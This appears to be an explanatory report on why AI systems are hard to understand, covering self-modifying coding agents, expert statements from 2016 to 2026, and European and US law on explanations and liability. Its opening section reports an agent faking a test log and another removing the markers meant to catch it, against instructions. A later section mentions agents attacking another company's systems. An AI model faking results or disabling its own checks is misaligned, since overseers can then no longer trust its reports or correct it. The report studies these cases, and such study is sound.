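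The system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software. The weights of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never change. What changes is the code around it, which determines what tools the model has and how it goes about a task. A cycle has five steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and those with few descendants.
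2. A language model reads records of tasks on which that agent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. The new version tries a set of real software problems.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

For example, early versions could read or replace only whole files. A later version could read selected lines and change one piece of text, and another tried several solutions and chose the best. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a widely used test, compared with 20% for the first agent. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

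The archive records which version each agent came from, every line that changed and the result of each test. This record helped when an agent faked a log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The researchers then added markers to detect invented logs and had the system work on reducing the problem. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to touch them. The researchers found out how it had done this by looking at the exact lines it had changed.

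The record is less helpful for explaining why a version did better. If an agent tries 200 problems and solves about half, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a version that scores 2 points more than its parent may be no better. A new tool may also help only because of another change made ten versions earlier. Someone could test this by removing one change at a time, but the log doesn't include the results of such tests.

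The record also doesn't explain the language model that proposes the changes and solves the problems. A programmer could understand every line of the agent's code and still not know why Claude responded to a particular bug as it did. Someone joining a team that inherits such a program at least has a history of its changes, while Weizenbaum's programmers often had no reliable history of their software. But the reasons in that history come from a model, and they may not reflect why it actually made the changes.

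People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing and proposing changes, and the system could not alter it. A 2026 successor, Hyperagents, can edit the part that proposes changes. Turing compared a learning machine's fixed rules to a constitution, and Hyperagents can amend part of its own. The researchers still set the tests, so they can measure whether a version has improved even if they can't follow how it improved.

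### Horvitz and West on opacity that compounds

In 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, argued that such arrangements could leave people further and further behind. They write that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding", according to *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*. They call the result operational opacity, in which people can still see and measure what a system does but find it harder to interpret how it came to do it. This applies Wiener's argument about time to how machines are made as well as how they are used.

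Horvitz and West describe a similar problem with groups of AI systems that exchange messages. If the systems adapt their messages for efficiency, people may be unable to follow how a group reached a decision, even when the group works well. They also think future models could learn to give the answers that evaluators expect. They argue that people should understand a model well enough to notice problems before they become hard to undo, but not necessarily in every detail.

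DeepSeek used the output of DeepSeek-R1 to train smaller models. Kou and colleagues found that one of these almost never wrote "wait" before this training and wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens afterwards. They examined 14 models that had learned from written reasoning in this way, and 13 picked up the word. Someone who studied only the final model might think it had discovered for itself how to reconsider. Kou and colleagues could trace the habit because the earlier versions were public. The developers of four other models had not released the starting versions, so outsiders could not make the comparison.

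Researchers studying opacity also use models to judge other models. The experiments with planted hints used a language model to check whether the reasoning mentioned a hint, and Goodfire used one model to test another's descriptions of neurons. Such judges can be wrong. When Kou and colleagues used a language model to judge how often other models revised their work, its judgments showed the opposite trend from those of human readers.

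Opacity does not have to compound at every step, though. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are faithful, and a judge accepts 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the others. It accepts 72 faithful explanations and 6 unfaithful ones, so 92% of those it accepts are faithful, up from 80%. But if the judge misses the same errors as the model that wrote the explanations, it might accept 90% of the unfaithful ones too. It would then accept 72 faithful explanations and 18 unfaithful ones, and the share would still be 80%, though people would have a reason to feel more confident in them. KataGo had this problem when it learned from games against copies of itself, none of which had learned to attack a ring of stones.

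Horvitz and West's argument is therefore strongest where the same model, or models trained on one another's output, build, judge and explain a system. It is weaker where something outside those models checks the results. DeepSeek's program compared answers with known solutions, and the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine came from real software problems that people had already solved. But one agent removed the markers meant to catch it, so an outside check works only if the system can't change the check.

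As a remedy, Horvitz and West suggest that AI systems that develop other AI systems should also produce explanations and supporting information. This would help if the explanations were faithful, but the accidental penalty at Google shows that penalising what a model writes can make the text look better without improving the model's behaviour. It would be safer to treat each explanation as a prediction and test it. If a system's explanation is that a new tool made its successor better, engineers can remove the tool and rerun the tests.

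## 2016 to 2026: what experts have said, and how strong each claim is

Most people who have heard that nobody understands AI heard it from an expert quoted briefly in a news report. Such a remark may mean that nobody understands these systems yet, that nobody can understand them in practice or in time, or that nobody ever could. Readers and reporters can easily confuse these claims.

### How "still can't" became "no human can"

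In 2017, Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, said of AlphaGo's surprising 37th move against Lee Sedol a year earlier, "We still can't explain it." He made the remark in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, where he also said it was "very difficult" to find out why a neural network had made a particular decision. Both claims are about what people don't understand yet. Winfield evidently thought people could do better, because he was leading a group of engineers writing a standard for explanations. He said that after a serious accident with a driverless car, it would be unacceptable to tell a judge that nobody understood why the car did what it did.

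The reporter introduced these quotations with a much stronger statement, that neural networks often learn rules "that no human can fully understand". Winfield had not said this, and the reporter did not credit it to anyone. A reader who remembered only the gist would probably think an expert had called the rules incomprehensible. The reporter may not have meant that they were incomprehensible, since the same article describes a full solution as "still years away".

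Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told the reporter that a complete record of every unit's activity would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". This quotation is easy to misuse in the same way, because Fern was explaining why his team planned instead to train a second network to pick out the activity that mattered most to a decision.

A Motherboard reporter also went further than the source, calling a proposed legal right to an explanation impossible to enforce. The source said only that a complicated enough machine is "almost impossible to completely explain".

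### Experts who came closer to "never"

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, went further than Winfield. He told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that intelligence might, by its nature, be only partly open to rational explanation. That would be a limit in principle, but Clune offered it as a possibility and gave no argument for it.

In late 2022, Clune suggested in Vice's *Scientists Increasingly Can’t Explain How AI Works* that people might do better to "abandon the illusion of explanation" and test models more rigorously instead. He expected opaque models to outperform readable ones on many tasks for the foreseeable future, and possibly for ever. This is a prediction about performance, not about whether researchers could one day explain opaque models. Clune also gave a good reason to try to explain them, because people who do not understand a system's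 reasoning may be unable to step in before a very bad decision.

According to WVTF's *Will Algorithms Erode Our Decision Making Skills* (2017), Rebecca MacKinnon, who ran a digital rights project at the think tank New America, said that machine-learning algorithms "quickly become opaque even to their creators", who "no longer understand" the logic. "No longer" describes Weizenbaum's neglected programs better than a neural network, whose creators never knew its rules. MacKinnon's expertise was in holding internet companies to account, so her remark is better evidence of how opaque these systems were to outsiders than of what engineers could find out.

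It is hard to find a named expert who has said that AI systems cannot be fully deconstructed because they learn and correct themselves, though people sometimes say this. Perhaps the nearest is the media theorist Felix Stalder, whom Eurozine quotes as writing that self-learning algorithms are "in many cases" too complex to understand even in retrospect. He thought people could test them by experiment but could no longer follow their logic. Stalder blamed complexity and did not mention self-correction, and his claim is about practice, since he says only "in many cases". Yampolskiy argues for a limit in principle, but he bases it on the length of explanations and the limits of human minds.

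The reasoning behind the unattributed claim is also weak, because even the one-weight model, which is easy to explain, corrects itself during training. Self-correction makes a system harder to understand if the system changes faster than people can study it or if people can't read the corrections, but neither is true of every system that learns.

### What Pichai, Bowman and 912 researchers said in 2023

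In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that people in the field did not fully understand their models and could not always tell why one had given a particular answer, though he said their ability to understand them was improving. Google had just released its chatbot Bard, so Pichai had little to gain commercially from the admission, although it may have made Bard's mistakes easier to excuse.

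The same month, Sam Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, published the paper *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. One of the eight was that experts are "not yet" able to interpret the models' inner workings. Of all these experts, Bowman is the clearest about how strong his claim is.

That autumn Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of them how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To meet this standard, the AI would have to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people could understand. Of the 912 who answered, 20% thought this was more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", which the survey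 defined as a 10% to 40% chance.

The other 80% include people who considered it an even chance, so they didn't all think it impossible. The question was also about what users would know and the explanations an AI gives of itself, so a researcher could have expected great progress in tracing circuits and still answered "unlikely".

In answer to another question, the median respondent gave about an even chance that by 2043 at least some leading systems could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". This suggests many researchers expected the problem to ease with time, but the comparison is rough because some leading systems could meet that standard before typical ones do. In the same set of questions, 69% thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

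With 912 answers, chance alone would move the 20% by only two or three percentage points. A bigger worry is that only 15% of the people invited took part, and they may have differed from those who did not. The respondents were also not expert forecasters, and their estimates of when machines would outperform people at every task depended on how the question was asked. Those who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. The answers are also three years old and predate models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

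### Hopfield's complaint about limits

John Hopfield, a physicist who helped found the study of neural networks, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. At a press conference the day the prize was announced, he said he was "very unnerved" by something he did not understand well enough to know its limits (Geo News, *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'*, 2024). He would not have called understanding "an essential need of the field" if he had thought it unattainable, so his claim also belongs with "not yet".

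Hopfield reasoned from physics that when many simple parts interact, the whole can behave in ways nobody would expect from the parts, and he feared that something unwanted might be "lying hidden in the works". He had studied such behaviour for decades, though he was 91 and not working on the newest models. Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) adds that he compared AI to gene editing a few decades earlier, when he and other scientists drew up ethical limits for it. They set those limits before they understood everything about genes.

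In a November headline, Delgado (2026) quotes Hopfield in Spanish as being very nervous about something so powerful when "we do not understand how it works". If this translates his 2024 remarks, it omits the words "well enough". In those remarks, Hopfield asked for enough understanding to know where the dangers lie, which is much less than a complete explanation.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most detailed statement by the head of a laboratory in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. For example, nobody knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. Anthropic had found 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even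 a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

Amodei said that nobody yet understands these models, but he was optimistic that people could. He wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that this was impossible, and that recent work on circuits had changed his view of the chances. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have something like a brain scan for AI, a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei feared that very powerful AI might arrive, perhaps in 2026 or 2027, before people understood it.

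Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the goal accurately, but the headline promised much more. A tool can detect most problems in a model without explaining any of them. The headline exaggerated how much people would soon understand, whereas the reporter who interviewed Winfield had overstated the limits on what they could ever understand.

Even the actual goal is hard to check, because nobody knows how many faults a model has. Two teams could estimate the number by searching separately. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together the teams would have found 23 of them. But the estimate assumes that the teams search independently, and two teams with the same tools may well miss the same faults. In the exercise Amodei described, one team planted a fault in a model and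 several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. That shows the tools can be useful, but not what share of unplanted faults they would catch.

By late 2026, the tools have become more useful, but the researchers who build them have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving safety problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now favours work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

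Lindsey justifies the change by writing that the team needs to find out why models have misbehaved, as it has done in several investigations of real incidents, and needs other ways to monitor models because what they write may reveal less and less. He does not argue that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The task Amodei set is therefore getting harder.

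### How much do Amodei's interests matter?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. Anthropic also took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, according to VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. He therefore gains if customers believe that opacity is a serious problem and that his company is close to solving it. But he also said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had invested in this research before it had commercial value.

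These interests are a reason to be cautious about his forecast, but they matter less for his admission that nobody understands the models. Pichai, a competitor, and Hopfield, who was not selling AI models, had already said much the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued for slowing down AI development. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Wiener made the same argument in 1960, but with a different cause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection is about who should set the pace, so Amodei could still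 be right about the danger.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. He still believed people could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### What Axios's experts said in September 2026

VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that "the world's smartest minds" concede that their control over the AI they build is incomplete, and that gaps in their understanding of it are the reason. The people they quote made narrower claims. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming extremely capable, which is a claim about AI's effects on the world. An engineer in 1900 could have known every part of a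 car without foreseeing suburbs or traffic jams. Similarly, Altman could not predict GPT-6 Astra's effect on the job market from a complete account of its weights.

Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Axios that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they can with ordinary software, and are "sort of growing it". This way of making AI systems helps explain why nobody understands them yet, but it doesn't show that they can never be understood, since botanists have learned a great deal about plants that nobody designed.

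Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests how well its models keep to their intended goals, wrote that checking models was "starting to get really hard". He thought researchers would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up. His claim is that checking is getting harder over time, and he bases it on his own work. It also suggests that Anthropic's tools could not yet reliably detect most problems.

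The column's best evidence that people are falling behind is the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The outside investigators could read the OpenAI agents' written reasoning, but there was too much for people to read unaided, so they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". None of the experts in the column said that people could never understand these systems.

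### Is a system a black box if you can read its weights?

In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* that neural networks are white boxes, the computer-security term for systems whose insides are open to inspection. They were right in that sense. Developers can read and change every weight and repeat an experiment as often as they like at little cost, which nobody can do with a human brain. But this access doesn't guarantee understanding. Anthropic's researchers, who have full access to Claude, still could not explain most of what it does.

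Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, went much further that year, telling a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. The firm was arguing against heavy regulation. Research then and since contradicts the claim, as do statements by Pichai, Bowman and Amodei, who know their own companies' models better than an investor does.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more careful case in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argued that algorithms are "fundamentally understandable". People can always examine a system's purpose, its design, and the outputs it gives for particular inputs. A company that deploys a system has also judged it fit for some purpose, and Kroll did not want companies to escape responsibility by calling it a mystery.

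This is a strong argument about accountability, but it relies on a broad meaning of "understand". By Kroll's standard, even the pneumonia networks that researchers would not use on patients were understandable, because people knew their purpose and could test their outputs. An expert canvassed by the Pew Research Center said that if a system learned its rules over time, people are unlikely to be able to predict its decisions from its published source code.

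### The case for using tools nobody understands

Some experts think that people worry too much about explanations. Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in *In Defense of the Black Box*, published in *Science* in 2019. She thought opaque systems were worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, or when they give the best results available. They can also suggest ideas for people to investigate, as a neural network's games did for the Go expert who learned the ring attack from them.

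Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. Joel Dudley, of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, helped develop Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of 700,000 patients to predict illnesses. He told Scientific American that the opacity of such models bothered him less if clinical trials could show they were safe, because "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes". Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it reduces pain until 1971.

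The comparison works best for a model that doesn't change. An aspirin tablet today contains the same molecule as one from an old trial, but a developer can replace a model within hours. A trial also shows what happens to its patients under the care they receive. A trial of the pneumonia networks might have exposed the asthma error, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had been sent home and died. Caruana and his colleagues found the error by reading a model, before anyone was harmed.

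David Weinberger, a writer and researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had a different objection to demanding explanations. According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he argued that simplifying a system so people can follow it would undermine its purpose, which is to handle more complexity than we can. He may be right about tasks such as recognising pictures, but Rudin and Caruana found that for data in tables, readable models often did about as well as opaque ones. Researchers can also simplify their description of a system without changing the system, as they do when they trace a circuit.

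Anyone who gives up on explanations has to rely on testing, as Clune recommended. But Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that while people can always train a system to produce the right type of output, it is often much harder to evaluate whether the outputs are correct. Holm's approach is therefore safest where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. It is much riskier where mistakes are rare but very harmful, because a system may give good results for years before anyone meets a case it gets wrong, as happened with KataGo.

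## 2016 to 2026: what the law demands of systems nobody can fully explain

Banks, hospitals and software companies already use self-learning systems that nobody can fully explain. European and American rules require tests and records, reasons for some decisions, and compensation when a product injures someone, but for the most part they do not require a full explanation. Several of the European rules have yet to take effect.

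| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Right to information about automated decisions (EU data protection law) | Applies since May 2018 |
| Change control plans for medical devices (US) | In law since December 2022 |
| Right to an explanation (EU AI Act) | Formally applies since August 2026, but probably has no effect until December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring (EU AI Act) | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
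| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (EU AI Act) | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| New Product Liability Directive (EU) | Covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, for instance because a contract requires it, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself.

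In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, of the University of Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed the following year, arguing that companies had to describe only how a system worked in general. Lawmakers had considered an explicit right to explanation and left it out of the binding articles. Articles 13 and 14 also use the same words about "logic" for information that a company gives when it collects someone's data, before there is any decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that a general description of the software would not help anyone contest a decision.

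The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since taken a position close to that of Selbst and Powles, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy even for that amount. Yet the firm told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

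An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to give her a list of scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in her case. However complex the system was, the firm had to explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

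So the court requires an explanation to be faithful but does not require it to be complete. A plausible story about equal weighting fails because the firm did not reach its decision that way. A printout of every multiplication in a neural network would also fail.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure deals with secrecy, but a judge who receives a billion weights in confidence still can't tell from them how the system reached its decision.

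### Working through a refused loan

Lenders often buy credit scores from other firms. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about the German agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the score suggests.

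Suppose a neural network scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the lender's computer refuses any below 60. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has missed two payments on an earlier loan and has lived at her address for a year. She scores 52. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result, so the lender changes her data and runs the same network again:

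| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refused |
| Five years at her address | 53 | Refused |
| Income of €2,300 | 56 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 58 | Refused |
| Income of €2,700 | 61 | Approved |
| Income of €2,300 and no missed payments | 64 | Approved |

The lender can now tell her which data it used, that she needed 60 points and got 52, and that an income of €2,700 would have been enough, or €2,300 if she had missed no payments. Her time at her address made almost no difference. The lender can write this explanation without anyone understanding any of the network's weights, and it is accurate because every score came from the network that produced the refusal.

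The last row also shows why the lender should test facts together as well as one at a time. The higher income adds 4 points and a clean record adds 6, but together they add 12. With a hundred facts there are 4,950 pairs, so the lender has to choose which changes to test and which to report, and that choice can mislead the applicant. A letter about income could be true in every detail and omit that a different postcode would have added 15 points. The ruling gives the applicant a right to know that the lender used her postcode, so she can at least ask about it.

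A list of SHAP values would be a poor substitute for these tests because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, she could not reliably infer from it whether a higher income would have helped.

The lender also needs to keep the network that made the decision. If it retrains the network every month and she complains after six months, the current version might approve her unchanged application or refuse it for different reasons, so it can't be relied on to explain the original refusal.

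### Why the AI Act's own right adds little so far

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a second right. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that organisations make with the help of certain high-risk AI systems. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring and recruitment among its high-risk uses.

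Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a bank employee considered carefully after looking at a score. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. Its wording also requires less than the CJEU did. A bank could perhaps comply by explaining the role of a score and the main elements of its decision, without explaining where the score came from.

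On the most natural reading, nobody can use Article 86 against a lender until 2 December 2027, even though the article has applied since August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start for credit scoring until the December 2027 date.

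Some people may have to wait much longer, because high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside most of the Act unless their design later changes significantly. An old credit model could therefore remain exempt for years, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether continued learning counts as a significant design change, because training can change every weight in a model while its code and structure stay the same. If regulators decide that it does not, the exemption would cover a system that behaves quite differently from the one first sold.

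### A medical device with permission to change

Regulators traditionally approve a particular version of a product. In the United States, a company generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that improves its software every few months could therefore have to apply several times a year.

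The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. Under FDA guidance, the company uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

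One early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It rates the quality of the picture during the scan and suggests how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, partly because of a study in which eight nurses with no heart ultrasound experience used it to take pictures that cardiologists then assessed. The FDA later highlighted the device because its maker had included a plan for future changes.

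A plan for software of this kind might let the company retrain the part that judges picture quality, using scans of more patients. Before release, each version would have to agree with experts on at least 90% of 1,000 new pictures. If the company wanted to use the software on children, it would have to apply again, because the plan would cover only adults.

The FDA can approve such a plan without knowing what the new weights mean, but it must judge whether the test is good enough. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures show a rare heart defect, a version could get all 10 wrong and lose just one percentage point of accuracy. A sensible plan therefore sets separate limits for important groups of patients.

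It also matters what each update is compared with. If the plan allowed each version to be one point worse than the previous one, ten updates could make the software ten points worse without breaking the plan's rule. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, called bio-creep, in 2021. Comparing every version with a fixed standard prevents it, but only for what the test measures.

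### How the AI Act treats continued learning

The AI Act uses a similar idea. Providers must assess a high-risk system before they sell it, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

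"Determined in advance" presumably means setting limits on what may change and how well the system must continue to perform, since no provider could list a learning system's future weights. The exception is easier to use than an FDA plan. The FDA reviews the plan, but for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. They can also choose how many future changes to cover in their first assessment.

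The law can be unclear even about routine retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's accuracy may shift between groups of applicants.

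CERRE also describes a hospital where several AI systems use one another's results. System A estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient. System C monitors patients afterwards and uses A's estimate to decide how quickly to raise an alarm. A's provider then retrains A on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose A used to put 200 of every 1,000 elderly patients in the high-risk group and now puts 120 there. System C is now slower to raise an alarm for the other 80, though nobody has changed C or tested it with the new estimates. The hospital may have become less safe even if each provider followed the rules.

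This is a problem for any law that approves systems one at a time. The fault lies in how the two systems fit together, so even a full explanation of System A would not solve the problem. The hospital could catch the fault by testing the whole chain after each update.

A system that keeps learning can also train on the effects of its own mistakes. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires providers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. Suppose a credit model wrongly learns that people in one district don't repay loans, and the lender refuses them all. The next round of training contains no loans from that district, so the data can't correct the error. The lender could detect it by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

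Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and trace what happened. A log might show which version of a model received which data and what it returned. That doesn't explain the result, but it makes the reruns in the loan example possible if the lender has also kept the old version. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019 and the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could lose the evidence long before a case like hers ended.

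The duties in these articles start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and many other regulated products. Enforcement may be uneven at first. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that shortly before August 2026, several countries had not appointed all the authorities they needed, although the original deadline had passed a year earlier.

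The Act also assumes that someone has decided what a system is for. CERRE points out that an AI agent with access to a company's files might start doing work that counts as high-risk, such as comparing job candidates, although nobody gave it that purpose. The rules on who becomes responsible when a system's purpose changes fit this case badly, because they depend on a person or company having made the change.

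### Who has to prove that a product was defective

When a learning system injures someone, the victim usually knows much less about it than the manufacturer does. The EU's 1985 product liability law required victims to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though not that the manufacturer was careless. For a neural network, that could mean explaining something that even the manufacturer can't explain.

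Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, keeps those basic requirements but makes them easier to meet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on a remote server, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

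Suppose a company starts selling an insulin pump in 2027 that learns from each user's data how much insulin to give. One user receives far too much and suffers a serious injury. Her case could go through these steps:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
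2. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
3. If the company hands over test results, logs and millions of weights, she may still find it excessively difficult to prove her case because of its technical complexity. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court presumes the rest.
4. The company can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with a log showing that she entered the wrong details about a meal.

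The directive's recitals list machine learning as one reason a case may be complex. They also state that a victim need not explain an AI system's characteristics, or how they make her case harder to prove, before the court can help her.

She could show that a defect is likely by counting what the pump does, without examining the network inside it. If 30 in every 10,000 users of this pump had a dangerous overdose last year, compared with 10 in every 10,000 similar users of other pumps, about two-thirds of the overdoses among its users would not have happened at the other pumps' rate. A judge would want to know whether the two groups were similar, and national law determines how likely the defect must be.

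Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. At least for compensation, this is close to the opposite of Matthias's responsibility gap, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault.

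In many countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might argue that nobody understands neural networks, so nobody could have found the fault. This argument should usually fail, because people can discover a fault without understanding its cause, as researchers did with KataGo. The defence also depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. The defence would be more persuasive for a fault that the best available tests could not have revealed.

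Under the directive, courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act could supply many such rules, but because its high-risk duties have been postponed, victims can't rely on them for a pump sold in 2027.

The directive's largest limit is that it covers only certain harms, namely death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover a refused loan, a lost job offer or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A wrongly refused applicant therefore has to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or the ordinary law of her country, and may have to prove much more.

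### What two investigations established in 2026

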